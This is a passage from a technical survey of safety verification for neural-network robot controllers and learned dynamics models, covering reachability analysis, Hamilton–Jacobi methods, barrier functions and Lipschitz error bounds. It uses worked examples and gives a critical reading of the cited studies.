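Even after this training, one controller can rarely be verified for the whole starting region. For the quadrotor in three dimensions, the proof for a single controller covered only 74.7% of the region, compared with between 96.9% and 99.0% in three of the other tasks. Wu and colleagues group the remaining cells by the obstacle they might hit, fine-tune a copy of the controller for each group, and repeat until every cell has a verified controller. In operation, the machine looks up its starting state and uses the matching controller for the whole run. This makes the description premise more demanding, because if a sensor error places the machine in the wrong cell,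 it may run a controller that nobody has verified for its true starting state.

### Verified horizons and their price

Wu and colleagues compared their controllers with those from six other safe reinforcement learning methods on five simulated tasks. Each horizon in the table is the largest number of steps over which the verifier proved safety for the entire starting region.

| Task | State variables | Verified steps | Best of six other methods | Average reward | Other methods' rewards |
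|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 326–383 |
| Vehicle avoidance, moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 287–393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 339–411 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 362–374 |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 79–145 |

The new controllers were also the only ones that stayed safe in every sampled run over full episodes of 500 steps. But the proofs cover much less time than the episodes. A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so a full episode is ten seconds of flight, while 50 steps are one second and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds.

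In lane following, the reward at each step depends on how close the vehicle is to driving along the centre of the lane at the target speed. The verified controller received 44% less reward than the best of the other controllers, which was trained with a method called RESPO. The RESPO controller had a proof over all 80 steps for 99.8% of the starting region, and its proof for the whole region covered only seven steps because of the remaining 0.2%. An engineer who could keep the vehicle out of those few starting states might reasonably prefer the RESPO controller. The case for the new method is much stronger on the 2D quadrotor with moving obstacles, where the reward was nearly the same and five of the six other controllers had no 50-step proof for any part of the starting region.

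All these proofs assume that Wu and colleagues' dynamics networks are exact, although the networks are tiny. For the 2D quadrotor, a network with two layers of six neurons approximates equations that contain the sine and cosine of the tilt angle, and the paper does not report the approximation error.

The ten million sampled starts for each task might have filled this gap, but Wu and colleagues do not state whether they simulated the motion with the network or with the original equations. Their remark that networks approximate "the dynamics of these environments" suggests that they used the network. If so, the perfect record shows only that the controllers remain safe beyond the verified horizon when the motion follows the network. If they used the original equations, the record is also evidence, though not proof, that the approximation does little harm.

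### Training the dynamics model as well

Shen and Chou apply the same idea to the dynamics model itself. Their tool, DiffReach, can differentiate through both its Taylor models and its CROWN bounds. To join the two, it requires CROWN's upper and lower lines to have the same slope:

Wx + b₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ Wx + b₂

This is equivalent to a linear Taylor model whose remainder runs from b₁ to b₂. The program can therefore pass a set from the controller to the dynamics and back unchanged, whereas earlier tools replace it with a box. In a test with a randomly initialised dynamics network of three 96-neuron layers, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than a CROWN analysis that bounds all the steps jointly, and its sets were only slightly larger.

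The bound loss is log(1 + V), where V is the sum of the computed set's widths over all state variables and time steps. The logarithm keeps one very large set from dominating the training. Shen and Chou also use a curriculum that lengthens the horizon while shrinking the box of starting states to its final size. Their loss doesn't depend on obstacles, so the model can be used in places the engineer hasn't seen. In tests from 1,000 starting boxes, the model produced much smaller sets than an ordinarily trained one but was slightly less accurate.

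There is a danger in rewarding a dynamics model for small reachable sets, because the size of the real reachable set is a fact about the machine. Suppose a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane really shrinks by a tenth at each step, from x to 0.9x, and the learned model is ax, with a single weight a. For training states spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean squared prediction error is (a − 0.9)²/3. The set that the model reaches in one step from that range has width 2a, so the full loss is

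(a − 0.9)²/3 + λ·log(1 + 2a).

With λ = 0, training finds the true value, a = 0.9. With λ = 0.1, the lowest loss is at about a = 0.78. After ten steps, the set computed from this second model is ±0.09, while the real vehicle can be 0.35 from the centre. The proof is correct for the model, but the real vehicle may leave the computed set at the first step.

In real models, which have many weights, much of the improvement may come from removing neurons that cancel one another, which does not change the predictions. Shen and Chou compared their sets with the simulations that supplied the training data. They simulated the true dynamics from 64 states in each starting box and found that the computed sets were close in size to the boxes around these samples. Similar size does not prove that the computed sets contain every state the system can reach, and a model trained this way needs its error measured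 on held-out data after training.

### Long horizons and 72 state variables

Shen and Chou also extended the quadrotor horizons to five times the length used in those tests. For the learned planning model, the median ratio of the computed set's volume to the sampled set's volume rose from 1.3 to 1.9. The planning model's task is easy because its state is only the drone's position and its action is a commanded velocity. For the neural flight controller, which they checked against the full 12-variable equations in continuous time, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 18.6.

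Those medians leave out the worst cases. Although training had penalised large sets, the computed set became infinite in 42% of the continuous-time runs, so those runs gave no usable bound. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces along the drone's three orientation angles reduced this share to 24%, and the ratio at the longest horizon to 6.2.

The experiment with 72 state variables involves six quadrotors, each pulled towards the centre of the group by spring-like forces. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, the computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs, and took 0.2 seconds to compute. Shen and Chou describe the group in terms of physical forces and mention no learned dynamics model for it, so the result appears to rest on known equations. It shows that the set computation can handle many variables, but not that a learned model of 72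 variables would give equally tight sets. Tightness also depends on the machine's structure. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the computed range of the arm's tip was about twice as wide as the sampled range in one direction, and using 512 pieces reduced this only to 1.4 times.

### Planning with reachable sets

Fast reachable-set computation can also help a robot choose its actions. Shen and Chou's planner generates many action sequences, predicts the motion for each with the learned model, and computes the reachable set around each prediction. It then ranks the sequences by task cost plus a penalty for any set that overlaps an obstacle or grows too large. The planner refines the best sequence, the robot carries out the first few actions, and the process repeats from the new state.

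In simulations of a drone passing an obstacle and a robot pushing a T-shaped block, this planner, with its reachable sets and specially trained models, did about as well as an ordinary one under small disturbances and succeeded more often under large ones. In one failed run, the ordinary planner placed the pusher too close to the block, knocked it by accident, and could not recover.

A planner that only penalizes overlap with obstacles can still choose an action sequence whose set of possible states overlaps one, if every alternative scores worse overall. To certify the chosen plan, the planner must separately check that the overlap is zero and have a safe fallback if it isn't.

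Shen and Chou ran the planner on a Kuka industrial arm pushing the T-shaped block, at about ten plans per second, or five with the refinement step. They call this evaluation "qualitative", and it shows that the computation is fast enough for real use. For this task, both the planning model and the continuous-time model were networks trained on data from a physics simulator, so moving to a real arm, block and table added a new source of error. They acknowledge this limit: "Guarantees are with respect to the learned dynamics." They suggest enlarging the sets by an error bound calibrated on data, for instance by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a margin for new ones.

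### Certifying the plans of a large generative model

Some robots now get their routes from generative models with millions of weights. These include diffusion models, which turn random noise into a trajectory, and vision-language models, which draw a route from a photograph and a written request. Current tools cannot verify networks of this size, however they are trained. Nath and colleagues therefore leave the large model out of the proof and treat a route it has already produced as a fixed list of points. A small network, typically with two hidden layers of eight neurons, steers the robot along these points, and the verifier checks only this network and the dynamics.

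The network receives the differences between the robot's state and the next few points on the route, so the robot can follow many routes with the same weights. The verifier bounds all 100 steps in one calculation, which is slower than working in segments but gives tighter sets. If the sets avoid the obstacles and end in the goal region, the route is added to a library. In operation, the large model generates a new route, and the robot follows the stored route most similar to it.

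Nath and colleagues verified this scheme with both known equations and learned dynamics. For a simple wheeled robot, they trained a dynamics network with three layers of 64 neurons on two million transitions generated from the equations. They verified the same steering network with both models over ten seconds of motion, which took 101 seconds of computation with the equations and 52 with the dynamics network. They also verified a drone moving in a vertical plane over five seconds with both kinds of dynamics, but had to split the starting set into 25 pieces for the learned model, compared with four for the equations. For a drone with 12 state variables, they used only the equations, and the proof took 36 minutes.

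Selection explains much of the improvement in safety. Of 126 routes from a diffusion model for the planar drone, 78.5% were safe when followed exactly. When the small network tracked the routes, 94.4% of the runs were safe. The certified system reaches 100% because it discards every route that fails verification. The guarantee therefore covers only the stored routes and starting states, and the large model is as unreliable as before. When a vision-language model replaced the diffusion model, only 16% of 50 unfiltered runs were safe.

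Computed sets can reveal a collision risk that random testing rarely finds. In a million random simulations of the planar drone following a route past an obstacle, Nath and colleagues found only seven collisions, while the computed set overlapped the obstacle straight away. The overlap was only a warning, which the seven collisions confirmed, although Nath and colleagues present it as certifying that a collision is possible.

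### What training does to the premises

For a fixed controller and a fixed dynamics network, these methods can establish the computation premise, apart from the rounding errors that affect all such programs. The proof does not depend on how the training went, because a sound verifier checks the finished networks. Training affects how often the check succeeds and over how many steps. It also helps with the separation premise. Wu and colleagues, for example, use it to move the computed sets away from particular obstacles. If an obstacle moves afterwards, the engineer must at least compare the sets with the obstacles again. This is quick if the controller does not react to the obstacle. Nath and colleagues needed about an eighth of a second for a stored library of sets.

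This training does not support the error premise in the same way. Suppose the real rotors of the 2D quadrotor deliver 1% less thrust at hover than the dynamics network predicts. The drone then accelerates downwards by an extra 0.1 m/s², and if the controller does not correct for this, it is 5 cm too low at the end of the verified second. The moving obstacles in that task are squares 10 cm across. A proof with a 5 cm margin would still hold despite the error, but training stops increasing the separation once the computed overlap is zero, and the memory of near misses only keeps old proofs from failing.

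Training could account for such errors if the program added an error set at every step before computing the loss. The formulation of Nath and colleagues already allows for a bounded disturbance at each verification step, but they assume the engineer knows the bound in advance.

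## Safe starting states and safety without a time limit

A forward reachability proof covers a set of starting states the engineer chooses and a fixed number of time steps. It doesn't show which other starting states are safe or whether the system stays safe after the last step. Backward reachability finds the safe starting states, and an invariant set removes the time limit.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

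Backward reachability starts from the unsafe set and finds every state from which the controlled system could reach that set within a given time. These states make up the *backward reachable tube*. A system that starts outside the tube stays safe for that length of time.

The state of the car that brakes at full force is its distance d from the obstacle and its speed v. If the deceleration can be as low as 4 m/s², the car may need v²/8 metres to stop. Given enough time, the tube therefore contains every state with d ≤ v²/8. This formula covers every starting state. To be safe, the car needs more than 3.1 m at 5 m/s, 12.5 m at 10 m/s and 50 m at 20 m/s. A forward proof would need a new computation for each starting set.

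The tube grows with the time allowed. A car that starts 10 m away at 10 m/s is outside the one-second tube, so a one-second certificate would pass it, but it is inside the 2.5-second tube. Any car that starts at up to 10 m/s stops within 2.5 seconds, so the part of the tube for those speeds does not grow after that. The states outside the final tube form an invariant set, because any state from which the closed loop could enter the tube could also lead to a crash and would already be in the tube. Since this set contains no unsafe state, a car that starts in it is safe without any time limit.

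### The Hamilton–Jacobi equation with model error as an opponent

The tube can be written down by hand only in simple examples. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes it by solving a differential equation. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Gupta and Hwang, 2020) sets up this equation for a learned dynamics model and a fixed learned controller.

Let l be a function of the state that is at most 0 inside the unsafe set and positive outside it. For the car, l = d. Let V(x, τ) be the lowest value that l reaches within τ seconds from state x under the most harmful model errors the error set allows. The tube for τ seconds is the set of states x where V(x, τ) ≤ 0.

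The learned model m predicts the state's rate of change, and the real rate is m(x, π(x)) + e. Each component of the error satisfies |eᵢ| ≤ Eᵢ, and the proof treats e as the move of an opponent who wants a collision. The equation follows in four steps:

1. Allow a short extra time δ. The worst outcome within τ + δ seconds is either the worst within τ seconds, or the worst within τ seconds after first moving for δ. So V(x, τ + δ) is the smaller of V(x, τ) and the minimum over e of V(x + δ(m + e), τ).
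2. For small δ, the value after the move is about V(x, τ) + δ Σ pᵢ(mᵢ + eᵢ), where pᵢ = ∂V/∂xᵢ.
3. The opponent makes Σ pᵢeᵢ as small as possible by choosing eᵢ = −Eᵢ where pᵢ is positive and eᵢ = +Eᵢ where it is negative. The sum is then −Σ |pᵢ|Eᵢ.
4. Subtract V(x, τ) from both sides, divide by δ and let δ shrink to zero.

The result is

∂V/∂τ = min{0, H}, with H = Σ pᵢmᵢ − Σ |pᵢ|Eᵢ and V(x, 0) = l(x).

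H is the *Hamiltonian*. The minimum with 0 keeps V from rising as the time allowed grows, since extra time cannot undo a collision.

We can check this with the car. Its distance changes at the rate −v, and its speed changes at the rate −5 with an error of up to 1. For V = d − v²/8, the slopes in d and v are 1 and −v/4, so H = −v + 5v/4 − v/4 = 0. This V therefore no longer changes with time, and it describes the same final tube as before.

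The sign of the error term is easy to get wrong. Gupta and Hwang give the equation for a goal set, where the opponent tries to keep the system out and the sum has a plus sign. They note that the opponent minimises when the set is unsafe. With a plus sign, the solution for the car would be d − v²/12, and the stopping distance from 10 m/s would be 8.3 m instead of 12.5 m, because the calculation would use the best brakes in the error set.

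### Controllers trained to avoid obstacles, and their safe starts

Gupta and Hwang trained a dynamics network on some of the recorded transitions and measured its errors on the rest. They set each error bound Eᵢ to three standard deviations of the error in the corresponding state variable.

In their main task, a simulated ground robot sets its speed and direction to drive from a circle around (0, 0) to one around (6, 4.5), past two rectangular obstacles. They trained three models on 300, 600 and 1,000 samples, respectively. For each model, they took three controllers trained for 100, 300 and 600 episodes, respectively, with a cost function designed to prevent collisions.

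All nine controllers were unsafe. For each one, the set of states reachable from the starting circle overlapped the second obstacle. Gupta and Hwang repeated the computation with the true equations of motion and got the same result every time, so loose error bounds did not cause the overlaps.

They then computed the backward tube from the obstacles and removed it from the starting circle. The remaining starts closely matched the safe starts found in simulated runs, with small errors for some controllers. For one controller, no safe start remained. More data or longer training did not consistently increase the safe share of the circle.

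In the aerial task, which has three state variables, a drone takes off and flies past two cylindrical obstacles using a model trained on 1,000 samples. The controller was again unsafe with respect to one obstacle. The recovered set of safe starting states was smaller than the set found by simulation, so the error was conservative.

These tasks are easy to verify because the state contains only position. The robot and the drone can change direction instantly, so they have no stopping distance.

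The error bounds are also weaker than the certificate requires. If the errors followed a normal distribution, 99.7% of them would lie within three standard deviations. But over 100 steps with two state variables, the chance that all 200 errors lie within the bounds would be only 58%, assuming they are independent. A larger error wouldn't necessarily take the robot out of the computed tube, but the proof would no longer cover that run. The controller may also later steer the robot into conditions that the validation data didn't include. Gupta and Hwang treat estimating model error as a separate problem and rely on existing methods for it.

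### What a grid solution proves, and what it costs

Gupta and Hwang solved the equation numerically. Their program stores V at the points of a grid, estimates its slopes from neighbouring points and advances τ in small steps. The values are approximate, so the computed boundary may lie on either side of the true one, and a state just outside the computed tube can be unsafe. Gupta and Hwang describe the tube as exact, in contrast to methods that enclose it in polyhedra, which would fill in curved and hollow shapes that a grid can represent.

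Refining the grid reduces this error, but a single run does not show how much remains. A grid solution therefore establishes the computation premise only if it comes with a bound on its numerical error. Refining the grid only where necessary can save computation. For example, the algorithm in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) starts at any resolution and subdivides only the cells it cannot yet classify.

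The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does when a program splits a starting set. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) computed a reference solution for a car with three variables on a grid with 101 points per variable, about a million in all. At the same spacing, six variables would need about a trillion points, or four terabytes at four bytes per value, and a quadrotor's twelve variables would need about 10²⁴ points.

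Lin and Bansal put the practical limit at about five variables. Gupta and Hwang report that their software has handled problems with ten variables, and argue that most physical systems fit within that limit. But Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) explain in *ConDR* that exact methods go beyond a few variables only when the dynamics split into self-contained parts. An ordinary neural network that predicts all the variables together has no such split.

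### Barrier functions

An engineer can use a *barrier function* to prove invariance without solving the equation. The engineer proposes a function h that is at most 0 on the unsafe set, then shows that the closed loop cannot bring h from a positive value to zero.

For the braking car, take h = d − v²/8. The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at −b, where b is the actual deceleration. Therefore

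dh/dt = −v + (v/4)b = v(b/4 − 1).

This rate is not negative as long as b is at least 4 m/s². In that case, if h starts above zero, it stays above zero, and because d is never less than h, the car never reaches the obstacle. The proof needs one inequality that holds for every state and every deceleration in the error set. It doesn't use a time horizon or growing sets.

Finding h is the hard part. In this example, h happens to equal the converged solution of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, so it gives the largest possible set of safe starts. A barrier function that an engineer guesses or trains usually gives a smaller set.

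The proof fails on the wet road in the same way as before. With b = 3, h changes at a rate of −v/4, so it falls by 25 cm for every metre travelled. When braking begins 13 m away at 10 m/s, h is 0.5 m. It reaches zero after 2 m, about 0.2 seconds after braking begins and 1.6 seconds before the crash.

For a car that isn't yet braking, it would be too strict to require that h never falls, because simply driving towards a distant obstacle lowers it. The usual condition is

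dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α. It guarantees that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which is always positive. With α = 0.5 per second, a car travelling at 10 m/s may keep its speed until it is 32.5 m from the obstacle, where h = 20. If it is still at that speed when h = 10, it must brake at 2 m/s² or more, and the required deceleration rises towards 4 m/s² as h approaches zero. A *control barrier function* is an h for which some permitted action meets this condition in every state, so it can restrict a controller without fixing every action in advance.

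### Neural value functions and checks by sampling

Bansal and Tomlin's *DeepReach* (2020) replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs V. At randomly chosen states and times, training differentiates the network to compute both sides of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation and reduces the difference between them, called the residual. Training needs no examples of correct values of V. The network uses sine activations because ReLU networks represent the slopes of V poorly.

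Unlike Gupta and Hwang's problem, the one DeepReach solves usually doesn't fix the controller in advance, so the Hamiltonian uses the best permitted action in each state. After training, the slopes of V also define a controller, which picks the action that raises V fastest.

The resulting V is entirely fitted. Hofgard proved in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) that, under technical assumptions, the network's output approaches the true V everywhere as the training loss approaches zero. But training stops at some loss above zero, and the theorem does not bound the network's error at that loss.

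Lin and Bansal correct the trained network by simulation. They sample N starting states that it rates as safe and simulate the learned controller from each. If any run ends in a collision, they raise the value required for a state to count as safe to the highest value among the failed starts, then sample again. The process ends when a whole batch passes. To show with confidence 1 − β that at most a fraction ε of the remaining set is unsafe, they need

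N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 75,683. The formula does not depend on the number of state variables.

In a task with nine state variables, three cars must avoid one another. The correction removed 26% of the set that DeepReach had rated as safe. Lin and Bansal then tested a million new starts from the remaining set and found violations in five of them. That rate is far below the permitted 0.1%, but the corrected set still contains starts from which the controller fails. They prove only a limit on the share of unsafe starts, and this limit assumes exact equations of motion. Their later paper, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), applies a second statistical method to the same problem.

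### Training the value function to err on the safe side

Ordinary DeepReach training penalises positive and negative residuals equally. If ∂V/∂τ is larger than the equation allows, the learned V can end up above the true value, making unsafe states look safe. Givens and colleagues train V to lie below the true value, which at worst makes safe states look unsafe.

They prove one part of the equation for any network weights. The learned V equals l minus a quantity that is never negative, so it can never exceed l. For the rest of the equation, they train the residual to be at most −ε, where ε is a chosen safety margin. If the residual met this bound at every state and time, V would never exceed the true value, even if the real Hamiltonian differed from the model's by up to ε. The margin thus plays the role of an error set, but how much model error it covers depends on the slope of V. For the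 car at 10 m/s, d − v²/8 drops by 2.5 m for each extra metre per second of speed, so an unmodelled loss of 1 m/s² in braking changes the Hamiltonian by 2.5 m/s.

After training, the learned functions satisfy the condition at most points but not all. They violated the inequalities that the proof requires at 1% to 3% of 200,000 random samples per task, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach. Givens and colleagues also used the learned functions to override a simple controller whenever V fell to zero. The table shows how often the simulated vehicles collided with this override when they started some distance from the unsafe set.

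| Task | State variables | No override | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and pursuer, relative positions | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Aircraft and pursuer, absolute positions | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Three cars | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor and a cylinder | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

A collision may have been unavoidable from some of these starting states. In the two aircraft tasks, the team could compute which starting states were truly safe. Even from those states, ConDR's aircraft collided in 7.8% of runs against a learned pursuer in the six-variable task. When the team changed the aircraft's speeds without giving the override the new values, the collision rate stayed steady until the relative change was about as large as ε, then rose.

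### Exact checks of neural barrier functions

For ReLU networks, a check of the finished barrier function can be exact, because its graph is made of flat pieces. A small barrier function for the braking car, valid up to 10 m/s, is

h = d − 1.25v − 1.25·ReLU(v − 5).

Below 5 m/s the rate of change is −v + 1.25b, which is at least 5 − v when b is at least 4. Above 5 m/s it is −v + 2.5b, which is at least 10 − v. Neither rate is negative in its own range. At 5 m/s the graph has a kink, so the check must cover both expressions there, and both pass. The function is therefore a valid barrier.

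It is also cautious, because at 10 m/s it requires more than 18.75 m of clearance instead of 12.5 m. With n equal pieces built this way, the clearance must exceed 12.5(1 + 1/n) metres, so certifying the car at 13 m takes at least 26 pieces. Realistic barriers with more state variables can have far more pieces, so checking them exactly takes a lot of computation.

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) automates this procedure for nonlinear dynamics. Its algorithm divides the barrier into linear pieces and solves an optimisation problem for each piece and each place where pieces meet. To save time, it examines only the boundary of the safe region and uses interval and linear bounds to rule out pieces that the boundary cannot cross. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for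 a barrier to be valid, so its algorithm can also prove that a proposed barrier is invalid. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) computes linear upper and lower bounds on the barrier's slopes and the dynamics. Its method handles much larger networks than tools based on logical constraint solvers.

An exact check can also use learned dynamics. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, fit one ReLU network to the closed loop under a fixed backup controller and another to the value function. A solver then checks, for these networks, that every state in the certified set satisfies the safety constraint and that one step from any state in the set stays in the set. If the solver finds a counterexample, training continues. Their new step is to search for whole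 regions of violations instead of single points. For a robot arm with six state variables, this raised the share of truly safe states that the certified set contains from 49% to 70%, and the final check took just over a minute on average.

Clement and colleagues' safety theorem applies to the real machine only if the fitted closed loop matches the true one exactly throughout the certified set. They suggest that a margin based on how fast the functions can change could account for any difference, but their reported proofs do not include one.

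In their simulations of a small racing car, the certified backup controller still collided in four of five runs when driving on its own. One possible reason is that the verified model holds the free width on each side of the car constant, whereas a new obstacle narrows it suddenly. The full system, which switches between a planner, the backup controller and emergency braking, had no collisions in five runs.

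### Learning the dynamics, the controller and the barrier in turn

Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, learn the dynamics, controller and barrier from data, in that order. They fit a neural differential equation to short runs with random steering and acceleration, then train a second network, the controller, to imitate an expert planner on an empty track. They learn the barrier last because its training labels depend on the learned dynamics.

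The method labels each state by simulating 22 emergency manoeuvres in the learned model for 1.5 seconds each. A state is labelled safe if at least one manoeuvre avoids the obstacle. A label based only on whether the car is currently touching the obstacle would miss states from which a crash is already unavoidable. Among states clear of the obstacle, the simulations reclassified 0.34% as unsafe at speeds below 1 m/s and 4.37% above 4 m/s. The barrier network then learns these labels by regression.

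While the car drives, the controller solves a small optimisation problem that adjusts how fast the steering and acceleration commands change to satisfy the barrier condition. Vamsi and colleagues prove that this problem always has a solution and that the commands never exceed the actuators' limits. They do not prove that the car avoids obstacles, because the barrier and the dynamics are fitted and the optimisation may relax the barrier condition, with a penalty, when it cannot meet it. They require h to be at least 0.2, the smallest margin they tried at which no unsafe state in the held-out data passed as safe. Another theorem limits how far one command can differ from the command that perfect models would give, but it applies only to a simplified version of the problem and requires worst-case errors for all three networks.

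In simulated racing at 4 m/s on 200 new track layouts, the planner alone crashed or left the track 12 times, and with the learned barrier it never did. With a conventional barrier derived from a simpler car model, 70 runs were unsafe. That model leaves out tyre slip and actuator delays, so the barrier's inequality was correct for the simpler model but not for the car being driven.

The learned barrier was more robust to wrong assumptions about friction. Its training data used a friction coefficient of 1.0. When the coefficient was 0.7, the planner alone was unsafe on 7 of 16 layouts and the combined system was unsafe on one. At 6 m/s, however, the front tyres reach the limit of their grip and the sign of the barrier's response to steering flips. The optimisation still finds a solution at every step, but that solution steers the car into the wall.

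### Motion policies that settle at a target

Some learned controllers make the time limit easier to remove because they always come to rest at a target. In *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026) study policies that are learned from demonstrated movements and assign a velocity to every position of a robot arm. With the policy fixed and no error set, each start has only one path. The value V is the smallest clearance from the obstacle along that path, which a simulation can find without solving the Hamilton–Jacobi equation.

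In principle the path never ends, but a stability proof limits how long the simulation must run. Suppose the policy comes with a function that proves the arm approaches the target exponentially at rate α. From a distance r, it stays within a small distance η of the target after

T = (2/α)·ln(Cr/η)

seconds, where C is a constant from the stability proof. If α is 1 per second, C is 1, r is 1 m and η is 1 cm, then T is about 9.2 seconds. As long as no obstacle lies within η of the target, a path that is safe until T is safe forever. Vats and colleagues prove this, and also that the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest invariant set free of collisions under the unmodified policy.

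When the policy is a neural differential equation, a network fitted to the smallest clearances in simulated runs replaces the simulation. The theorem applies to the true V, and the paper does not prove that the fitted network never overestimates it. When V indicates danger, a barrier condition on V changes the arm's velocity, and the arm then leaves the path checked in simulation. The slope of V can also jump where the arm could pass an obstacle on either side, so the method picks one side.

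In tests on a real arm with a fixed obstacle, this method began to correct the motion 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before the closest approach, while a barrier based only on the current distance began about 0.1 seconds before. The arm did not collide with the obstacle under either method. The theorem assumes that the arm moves at exactly the planned velocity, so extending it to the real arm would require a bound on the tracking error.

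## Bounding model error by assuming smoothness

Reachability analysis and barrier functions both need an error set that bounds the learned model's error at every state and action the machine may encounter, but neither method provides one. One way to estimate the set is to run the machine, record how far each real step lands from the model's prediction, and make the set as large as the largest measured error. This accounts for only the finitely many states and actions in the data, and the error could be larger at others.

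### Why measurements alone are not enough

Suppose an engineer measures a car's deceleration at every whole number of metres per second from 1 to 20, and the learned model predicts each value perfectly. At speed v, the true deceleration could still differ from the prediction by

A·sin(πv).

This expression is zero at every whole number, so it agrees with all twenty measurements. At 10.5 m/s it equals A, and nothing in the data limits A. Measuring at the halfway speeds as well rules out this curve but not A·sin(2πv). For any finite list of speeds v₁ to vₙ, the product A(v − v₁)(v − v₂)...(v − vₙ) is zero at every listed speed, and A can still be any size. A separate test set doesn't help, because it only adds more speeds to the list.

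*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) describes estimating the worst-case model error from data as "impossible in a general setting". Engineers therefore have to assume some connection between the measured states and the unmeasured ones. They usually assume smoothness, meaning that the error changes only gradually as the state changes. The main alternative, conformal prediction, assumes that new cases are statistically like past ones.

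### Lipschitz bounds

A function is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant L if its value changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. If the model's error has this property and equals e at a measured point, then at distance r from that point it is at most

e + Lr.

In the braking example, suppose the measured errors are at most 0.2 m/s² and L is 0.6 m/s² for each m/s of speed. Every speed in the range is within 0.5 m/s of a measured one, so the error is at most 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 m/s² throughout. The steepest slope of the hidden curve A·sin(πv) is πA, so this L limits A to 0.19 m/s². If L is 2, the same measurements give a bound of 1.2 m/s², which is more than the ±1 m/s² in the braking certificate.

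The bound also requires the error to depend only on the model's inputs. On the wet road in the braking example, the deceleration is 2 m/s² lower at the same speed, so the error changes by 2 m/s² while the inputs stay the same, and no finite L exists.

Like a Hamilton–Jacobi grid, the data set grows exponentially with the number of variables, which here include actions as well as states. At ten points per axis, six variables require a million measurements and twelve require a trillion. For a given grid spacing, a point can also be farther from the nearest measurement in higher dimensions, up to half a spacing away in one dimension and 1.73 spacings away in twelve. Halving that distance in twelve dimensions takes 4,096 times as much data.

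The data don't have to fill the whole space, however. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021) proved in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that enough measurements along a line through a state can shrink a Gaussian process model's uncertainty at that state to zero. A machine that stays close to its training data therefore needs far fewer measurements than one that may go anywhere.

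### Planning only where the model is reliable

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, built a motion planner on this idea. They do not assume that the engineer knows L. They estimate it from a separate set of samples:

1. Draw many random pairs of inputs, compute how steeply the model's error changes between the two points of each pair, and keep the steepest slope.
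2. Repeat this to collect many such maxima.
3. Fit a *reverse Weibull* distribution to them. According to extreme value theory, the maxima of large batches approach one of three families of distributions. If they follow this one, they have a finite upper limit, and that limit is L. A standard statistical test checks the fit.
4. Add a margin, based on the uncertainty of the fit, so that the estimate exceeds the true L with a chosen probability.

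Knuth and colleagues set this probability to 97.5%. The method needs two more constants, each with the same probability, to describe how quickly the learned model itself varies, so the overall probability is 0.975³, or about 93%. This overall probability applies to the whole guarantee, however long the robot runs.

The theory holds only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch, and passing the test shows only that the sampled slopes are compatible with the distribution. If the error is steep only in a patch that fills a millionth of the region, both points of a random pair land in that patch about once in a trillion draws. A pair with one point outside the patch gives only the average slope between the two points. The method therefore doesn't require L to be known, but it assumes that the steepest slope can be inferred from the sampled ones.

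With an estimate of L, the planner can define a trusted region. It discards training points where the model fits poorly and draws a ball of radius r around each of the others. Within these balls, the error is at most

ε = Lb + e,

where b is the largest distance from any point in the region to the nearest training point, and e is the largest training error in the region. The plan must stay at least ε inside the region's edge, so that a step that lands ε away from its target still ends where the bound applies.

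Errors could still add up from step to step, so the controller uses feedback to correct them. The learned model has the form g₀(x) + g₁(x)u, where x is the state and u is the action. When the robot lands slightly off course, the controller solves a linear equation for the action that the model predicts will take it exactly to the next planned state. The real robot then lands within ε of that state, so it never strays more than ε from the plan, however long the plan is. The planner accepts a step only if the equation has a solution for every state within ε of the plan. In general, this requires at least as many action variables as state variables, which rules out an ordinary quadrotor with twelve state variables and four rotors.

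Knuth and colleagues' simulated quadrotor has six state variables, for position and orientation, and six actions that set their rates of change directly, so it has no momentum or stopping distance. They trained the model on nine million samples, equivalent to a grid with fewer than four points along each of the twelve input axes, and used another million to estimate L, which gave an ε of 0.134. Over 100 random pairs of start and goal, the drone strayed from its plan by about 0.01 at most. With a baseline planner that lacked these checks, it strayed by 10.6 on average and 153 at worst, even though Knuth and colleagues credited the baseline with the better result from two models, one of them trained on all ten million samples. Among obstacles, the drone completed 500 of their method's plans without a collision, while the baseline planned a path outside the trusted region that the drone could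 not follow, and the drone collided.

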